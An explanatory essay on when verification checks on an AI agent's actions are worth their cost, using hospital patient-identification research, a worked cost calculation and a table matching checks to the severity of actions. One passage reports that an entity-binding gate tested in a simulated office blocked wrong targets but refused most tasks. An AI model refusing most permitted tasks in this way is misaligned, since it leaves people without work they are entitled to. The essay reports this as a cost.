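The same check costs about 22 times as much per mistake prevented in outpatient clinics as on the wards, because there are fewer mistakes to prevent. A company that checks every action its agent takes will probably find the same, and spend most of the money on routine actions where the target was never in doubt.

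Green and colleagues found that doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each prompt. That comes to 1.5 hours, or about 1,300 prompts, for every counted mistake prevented. NEJM Journal Watch puts the extra time at 2.1 minutes per shift. Whether the prompt is worth this time depends on how many of the prevented mistakes would have reached a patient. If one goes unnoticed for every 50 that doctors correct themselves, and the prompt prevents both kinds equally, doctors spend 75 hours for each unnoticed mistake prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the mistake is an order for a fatal drug, but not if it is a duplicate blood test.

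A check can be worthwhile for some of an agent's actions but not others. Suppose an agent picks the wrong target in two of every 1,000 actions, and a retyping check catches 40% of those mistakes. Each check takes 6.6 seconds of someone's time, at £30 an hour, and the check wrongly stops 1% of good actions, at a cost of £5 each. Over 1,000 actions, it costs about £55 in time and £50 in wrongful stops, and prevents 0.8 mistakes on average. It is therefore worth having if a mistake does more than about £131 of harm. Sending a £500 bonus to the wrong person would probably meet that threshold, but sending them a calendar invitation would not.

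An extra check should have to pass the same test, counting only the errors that existing checks miss. If the screen already shows a photograph at the top, a pop-up can prevent few additional mistakes but still requires a click every time.

### Matching the checks to the action

The table shows which of seven steps are worth requiring by default for each of four kinds of action. An organisation could relax these requirements where its own tests show that the steps catch nothing.

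| Action | Steps with some test results behind them | Steps that rest on argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or drafting | Unique identifier | None | Most mistakes are cheap to correct |
| Sending or paying | Unique identifier; search for rival candidates; second source for a new payee | Record's age; short delay; named approver for large sums or sensitive messages | Hard to take back, but too frequent to investigate every time |
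| Deleting, or cutting off a service | Unique identifier; search for rival candidates | Record's age; second source; contact with the person affected; delay; named approver | Waiting usually costs little, and recovery may be impossible |
| Reporting someone to the authorities, or sending force | None under comparable conditions | All seven, with contact and delay waived if they would endanger someone or let a suspect destroy evidence | An innocent person can lose their liberty or life |

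The evidence in the middle column is weaker than it looks. The best evidence for using a unique identifier comes from the retyping trials, which involved doctors, who know their patients. The entity-binding gate, which compares rival candidates, eliminated wrong targets in a simulated office but also refused most tasks. The evidence for checking a second source is the British payment data, which had no comparison group. None of these results comes from an AI agent making real payments.

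Even in hospitals, there is little evidence that searching for rival matches works. The American guidance grades each recommendation, and Weatherford and colleagues list photographs and wristband scanning as "strong", meaning that studies have found improvements. A warning that several patients have similar names is graded only "medium", meaning that it is supported by common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm without it. Hospitals recommend the step because it makes sense, and the table includes it for the same reason.

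A unique identifier protects against more errors if it includes a check digit, an extra digit that a computer calculates from the others. Swapping two digits then normally produces an invalid number, which the system can reject. A check digit doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong person's number.

Checking a record's age takes almost no effort, and an agent could do it before every action. The check appears only in the lower rows because a stale record matters little when the agent is drafting a letter that someone will read before it is sent. When the agent is reading confidential material, opening the wrong medical file, for example, is already a disclosure, so the second row fits better than the first.

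The table lists a named approver only for rare or severe actions, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and requests are many. The payments row omits contact with the person affected because someone who is sent a bonus by mistake has little reason to turn it down, whereas a customer about to lose a service will complain. The law already requires verification for some of these actions, such as American benefit cuts based on computer matching.

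### When there is no time

In an emergency, the steps that depend on another person are the first to fail. The caller may be unconscious or the approver busy, and a delay may kill the patient. In hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews every drug order before anyone gives the drug, but *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes an exception for critically ill patients who could be harmed by waiting.

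People under pressure may skip other checks. In a chemotherapy unit, researchers found that nurses were interrupted 57% of the time while checking drug labels against the order system. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports that interrupted nurses often skipped the comparison with the order or the patient's wristband. Staff interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* thought a distraction-free zone would help with double checks in emergency departments, where quiet is hard to find. A control room that relies on a second person's approval during a major incident has the same difficulty.

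A unique identifier fails when nobody knows who the patient is. The American guidance requires hospitals to be able to give such a patient a temporary number and merge it with the permanent record later. Staff can then treat "unknown man, bed 4" without guessing that he is the John Smith already on file, whose allergies and blood group may be different. An agent could similarly attach an alert to a temporary case instead of forcing a match with an existing person.

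Software that blocks an action needs an override. While testing its retyping check, the Bronx hospital found that the software could stop a clinician who misidentified a patient from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit, and it fixed the fault before launch. In an emergency, the safer design lets the clinician go ahead after a warning and records the override for someone to review the same day.

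When a check can't be done before acting, it can often be done during the action, as when a dispatcher keeps questioning the caller while the ambulance is on its way. This works because the crew can change course. An action that is over as soon as it begins, such as forcing a door, can only be checked beforehand, but a glance at the house number takes so little time that urgency is rarely a reason to skip it.

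Not acting can be the irreversible choice. Weatherford and colleagues describe a team that let a patient in cardiac arrest die because of a "do not resuscitate" order. The order belonged to another patient, whose record someone had opened by mistake. The team could have started resuscitation at once and checked the patient's wristband against the record while it continued, since they could stop at any point if the order proved to be that patient's.
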